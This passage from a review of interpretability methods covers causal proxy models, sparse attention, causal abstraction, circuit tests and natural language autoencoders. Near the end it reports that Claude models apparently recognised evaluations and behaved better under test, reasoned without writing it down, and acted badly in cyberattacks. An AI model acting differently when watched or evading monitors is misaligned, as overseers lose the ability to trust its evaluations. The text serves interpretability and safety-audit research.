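Bridges and adapters are trained without edits, but Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) included edits in training in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*. Their original models predict star ratings from restaurant reviews. The training data pairs reviews with versions that a person rewrote to change a single concept, such as the quality of the food.

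The surrogate, called a causal proxy model, starts as a copy of the original network and is trained on two tasks. The first is to match the original's output on an unchanged review. For the second, the researchers reserve part of the surrogate's hidden state for each concept, such as food. They run the surrogate on the unchanged review but replace the food part with its value from another review that has the desired opinion of the food. The surrogate then has to match the original's output on the first review rewritten to express that opinion.

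For an original model based on BERT, this reduced the average error in predicting how the ratings would change to 0.45, from 0.74 for the best earlier method. But a second version, which receives the change as an extra token and doesn't edit a hidden state, also had an average error of 0.45. So a surrogate can make accurate predictions about changed inputs without storing each concept in a known place.

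Edits to the surrogate don't show where to edit the original, because training puts information about food in a part of the surrogate that the researchers chose, and the original may store it elsewhere or spread it out. The method matches an internal edit in the surrogate to a changed *input* in the original, so it provides no translation t for internal edits. Because the surrogate classifies reviews about as well as the original, Wu and colleagues suggest using it in the original's place.

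### Changing the original model instead

Sparse post-training also replaces the original model, using a version trained further to be easier to interpret. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave every attention connection between two tokens a gate that can close it completely. Training minimises the number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss near a fixed limit.

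GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, with a loss target of 3.50 compared with the original 3.48. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with a target of 2.29 compared with 2.25. To explain most of GPT-2's behaviour on a task that involves copying letters, Draye and colleagues needed 9 attention heads in the sparse version and 61 in the original. Training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo-7B, each on a single GPU.

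If the sparse model is the one being used, edits to its heads don't have to be transferred to another model. This solves only part of the problem, because the MLPs are as hard to interpret as before. Draye and colleagues still had to train CLTs to study them, and edits to CLT features can fail to transfer for all the usual reasons.

For someone who wants to understand the *original* model, the sparse version is another surrogate. On two tasks, the sparse and original versions of GPT-2 shared only about 40–50% of their most important heads. For individual connections, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expect such differences because they aim to reorganise the computation, not preserve it.

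## What evidence supports a causal claim about the original model

Hanna and colleagues changed Gemma-2's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" by weakening Texas features and strengthening California features. A researcher could cite an edit like this to support any of four claims, which the table orders from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Test that would support it | Mistake that the test rules out |
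|---|---|---|
| The surrogate contains a path from Texas to "Austin" | Remove the Texas features inside the surrogate and see whether its preference for "Austin" falls | The path looks strong in the graph, but other paths cancel it |
| Editing the Texas direction changes the original model's answer | Make the edit in the original model and compare it with other edits of the same size | Any edit this large would change the answer |
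| The original model normally uses the Texas feature to find the capital | On ordinary prompts, weaken the feature or give it the value it has on another real prompt | The direction can produce the answer but normally plays no part in it |
| The original model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin | Edit each step, then check which later steps change and which stay the same | The model takes a different route that happens to respond to the same edit |

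A claim can be true of the surrogate but misleading about the original model, as with the CLT's shortcut in the XOR network.

An edit that changes the output in the intended way is enough for someone who only wants to control a model, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the edited direction. For example, steering with a feature for hair makes Gemma-2 write about hair even on prompts where the feature would otherwise be inactive.

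To show that the original model normally uses a feature, researchers have to test it on ordinary prompts and at values it naturally takes. Even then, a natural value can form an unnatural combination with the rest of the activation, and the edit may work through a pathway that is usually inactive. A failed edit is also hard to interpret, because later layers can compensate for the removal of a feature that the model does use.

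### An invented example

Suppose a language model tends to continue "Yesterday she" with "walked" instead of "walks". In an attribution graph, a feature P, labelled "past time", activates a general past-tense feature, which promotes the past form of the verb. A researcher measures the logit of the past form minus the logit of the present form. This difference averages 3.0 without any edit.

Before editing the original model, the researcher writes down three predictions:

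- Removing P will lower the preference for the past tense by 2.0.
- It will lower this preference equally for regular verbs, such as "walked", and irregular verbs, such as "went".
- It won't change the model's preference for "were" over "was" after a plural noun.

Fixing the predictions in advance prevents the researcher from choosing the layer, steering strength or measure that makes the result look best. The researcher then tests them on 200 prompts that played no part in finding P, with these invented results:

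| Edit to the original model | Change in preference for the past tense |
|---|---|
| Remove P, regular verbs | −1.2 |
| Halve P, regular verbs | −0.6 |
| Copy P's value from "Yesterday" prompts into "Today" prompts | +1.1 |
| Subtract one of 100 random vectors of the same length | between −0.3 and +0.3 |
| Remove one of 50 unrelated active features, scaled to the same length | between −0.5 and +0.4 |
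| Remove the matching feature from a second dictionary | −1.0 |
| Remove P, new time expressions such as "In 1987" | −0.4 |
| Remove P, irregular verbs | −0.1 |

Removing P has a larger effect than any of the controls, so the size of the edit can't explain the result. The unrelated features are a stricter control than the random vectors because active features point in directions along which the model's activations actually vary, while a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions usually has little effect on any particular output.

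If P were no more relevant than the 50 unrelated features, it would have the largest effect of the 51 about 2% of the time. But if the researcher tried 20 candidate features and reported only the best, that candidate would have the largest effect of all 70 features about 29% of the time, even if none of the 20 were more relevant than the unrelated features. The researcher should report every candidate, or compare the best candidate with the best of 20 unrelated features.

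Halving P has half the effect of removing it, so the result doesn't depend on an extreme edit. A second dictionary gives a similar result, so the result doesn't depend on one training run. This matters because two CLTs for the same model gave very different results in Jacopin's rhyming experiments. Copying P's value between real prompts has an effect in the opposite direction to removing P, which is further evidence that the model normally uses P.

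However, the label "past time" seems too broad. The effect on prompts with "In 1987" is within the range of effects from the unrelated features, so P may represent only words like "yesterday". The result for irregular verbs is also evidence against the general past-tense step in the graph. The model may instead go directly from "yesterday" to the ending "-ed". Reporting only the drop of 1.2 would leave out both failures and the surrogate's predicted drop of 2.0.

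All these measurements use the original model's output. If the researcher had measured the next feature in the graph instead, the arithmetic of the residual stream would have almost guaranteed a drop. Only the prediction about "were" and "was" checks whether the edit is specific. If that preference had also fallen by 1.2, P might have been affecting verbs in general.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a mathematical account of what it means for a network to follow a simpler algorithm. They note that, in one sense, researchers already know every causal fact about a neural network, because they can read all its weights and compute every step. But researchers still lack a description that people can understand and that is faithful to those details.

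Their theory treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for computing each variable from others. Each variable in the algorithm corresponds to its own group of variables in the network, and a function converts the group's values into that variable's value. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if matching edits to the two always have matching results. If the network spreads a concept across many neurons, the researcher first rewrites the activations in new coordinates that give the concept its own group. This change must be reversible so that the researcher can turn an edit back into neuron activations.

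The usual test is an interchange intervention, the kind of swap Mueller and colleagues used for the carry in addition. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm computes a + b before adding c. An algorithm that computes b + c first would give the same answer on every unedited input, so the researcher has to edit the activations to distinguish the two. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the activations that supposedly store a + b with those from a run on (4, 5, 7). The network should output 9 + 3 = 12 if those activations store a + b, but 1 + 12 = 13 if they store b + c.

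Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts. It treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, so an algorithm that is right about 90% of swaps may still be a useful approximation. Geiger and colleagues are optimistic about applying the theory to neural networks because researchers can measure and change every part of a network exactly, which they can't do with a brain or an economy.

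### Why a flexible map can align anything

The theory doesn't limit how complicated the change of coordinates can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a limit, almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task.

In a simplified version of the argument, each input has a number, and the map describes the network's activation on input 5 as (5, 5) and on input 2 as (2, 2). The algorithm's variable depends on the first number. Copying this variable from input 5 into a run on input 2 gives (5, 2), which no real input produces. The map can therefore translate (5, 2) back into any unused activation, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Repeating this for every pair gives perfect accuracy with a map that is just a lookup table.

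The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are, and that each produces a different activation at every layer. It also assumes that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output, and that the network has enough variables, in a suitable order, to match those of the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions hold approximately for real language models.

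They also showed that a computer can learn such maps. They used the same task as Makelov and colleagues, naming the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. They trained maps for Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, including untrained models with random weights. With a complex enough map, the accuracy on swaps was close to 100% even for the untrained models.

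The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training. The accuracy of a linear map, which only rotates or reflects the activation space, rose roughly in line with the model's ability. This makes the linear result more believable, but Sutter and colleagues have no formal argument for preferring a linear map. The linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, which suggests that it too had partly learned the task.

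The learned map failed when the test prompts used names that had not appeared in training. New prompts with the same names would not have exposed the problem, so held-out prompts have to differ in ways that a map could memorise. Even so, passing this test would not prove that the network follows the algorithm.

The theorem doesn't directly undermine an edit that adds a dictionary feature's fixed decoder vector, because that translation is very simple. It matters more for translations that researchers train to make edits succeed, for which a network with random weights is a useful control. If the edit works equally well there, its success is weak evidence about what the real network learned. Makelov and colleagues found a case of this with a linear method, when an edit to GPT-2 still worked after they randomised an MLP's weights.

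### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for circuits. A circuit here is a subset of the connections between the original model's attention heads and MLPs, so no surrogate is involved. To run a circuit on its own, they replace the values on all other connections, usually with values from a prompt in which they have changed the key words. They set three strict standards:

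- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's score should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant one. To create irrelevant connections for comparison, they add random paths to the circuit.

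They tested two circuits that programmers had built into small models and four that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated phrase | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Naming the person who receives something | Fail | Fail | Fail |
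| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits that failed were still much better than chance. The last two in the table, both from GPT-2 small, matched the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But they contained unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about half from the circuit for years, and about 20% from the circuit for names, without making either less faithful.

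The choice of control changed some results. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size made from the remaining connections. The documentation circuit no longer passed this test when the random circuits could include any connection in the model. Removing the circuit for names or the one for years did more damage than removing every connection in the model, but only when the replacement values came from altered prompts, not when they were zero. Damage from removal can therefore partly reflect the replacement method.

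Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A circuit passes if the test finds no clear difference or dependence, which can happen because there are too few prompts to detect one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real problem.

### How stable the discovered circuits are

A circuit can pass tests on one set of prompts even if a slightly different set would have led to a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this sensitivity to the choice of prompts in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its chat version, on three grammar and reasoning tasks. The study used common methods that estimate each connection's importance from gradients.

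They repeated the search using bootstrapping, which draws prompts at random from the original set and allows repeats. They also repeated it with new prompts and with paraphrases. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| What changed | Average overlap | Prompts on which the circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
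| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

If two circuits have 100 connections each, an overlap of 0.561 means they share about 72, and 0.79 means they share about 88. The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for one of the tasks.

Some of the instability comes from the model itself. In GPT-2, on the task with names, the standard deviation of each connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. With the gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

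The search settings also affected which circuit was found. On the task of choosing a later year, one combination of settings gave the chat model a circuit with 28 connections, and another gave it one with 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086), but both disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts. Their behaviour therefore gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

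These results may exaggerate how unstable a good circuit would be. On the other two tasks, the chat model's circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so the searches had not found an adequate explanation. The overlap measure also counts minor connections as much as important ones, so it could miss a stable set of important connections.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the search on resampled prompts and report the average overlap and how much the circuit's error varies. They also recommend trying other settings and other ways of corrupting the input. They did not study attribution graphs, which usually describe a single prompt. Researchers could test these graphs similarly by building them for many similar prompts and with a second dictionary, then reporting which features and connections recur.

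### Whether a useful tool needs a faithful explanation

Researchers disagree about how much of this evidence they need. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that a surrogate's success at matching a model can't show that the surrogate's explanation is true. They mainly criticize the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA uses one language model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true explanations.

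Šekrst and Geld imagine an NLA that describes an activation as a response to words like "sorry" and as the model's decision to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough to rebuild the activation, so a false account of its purpose could score as well as a true one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score measures closeness to the activation, not truth. The experiment didn't test claims about what an activation does inside the model.

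Their argument is weaker against edits, because running the original model can show that a prediction about an edit is wrong. In one case, an NLA description suggested that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the word to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions and steered the model with the difference. The line ended in "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests are partly independent of the surrogate, but point out that the surrogate still produces the edited vector.

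They propose that researchers test a sample of explanations with interventions that could prove them wrong, and report an activation's identity separately from claims about its purpose. They also want to require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. An untested description may be enough to suggest an experiment, but not to clear a model in a safety audit.

Other researchers put more weight on whether a tool solves a problem. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses practical safety problems and judges its methods by experimental results.

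*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a case in which interpretability partly repaired a broken evaluation. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

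The edit clearly changed the model's behaviour, but interpreting the 8% requires controls. The edit may have revealed how the model would behave outside a test, or it may have disrupted the model enough to cause bad behaviour. Steering with unrelated vectors of the same size would help separate these explanations. If those also produced misalignment in about 8% of cases, the result would be little evidence about awareness. The original 0% also shows the risk of judging a tool only by its test results, since the model had passed those tests for the wrong reason.

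Anthropic's later audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used NLAs to look for the same kind of awareness. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a research summary, NLA outputs showed signs of awareness at a rate above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these, the model never mentioned being tested. The rate on control transcripts from ordinary use was 4%, so a result only just above 5% would be weak evidence. Interventions provided stronger evidence, because the measured rate changed as predicted when researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness, or made the prompts more realistic.

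Šekrst and Geld accept that these interventions show some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But they argue that intervening on a state that represents whether a prompt looks artificial would give the same results, so this evidence doesn't establish that the model believes it is being tested. Artificial-looking prompts from real users, and very realistic tests, could help distinguish these two explanations.

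In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team also announced that it had shifted its focus from fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their text. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop monitoring methods that inspect activations directly. The team also investigates why models have behaved badly, including in cyberattacks on real systems.

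The evidence needed depends on the use. A monitor that reads activations has to detect bad behaviour reliably, including in new situations, but doesn't have to identify the cause. An investigation into why a model attacked a real system needs evidence that a particular internal state contributed to the attack, though it may not need a complete account of every step.

Another response is to avoid surrogates altogether. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers overestimated superposition and can study a network's own neurons directly. By Cammarata's count, 99–100% of last-layer neurons in newer image models are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in an older model that shaped the field's views. If the hypothesis is right, researchers could edit neurons without translating anything from a surrogate, but they would still need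 controls to show that the model normally uses a neuron as its label suggests.
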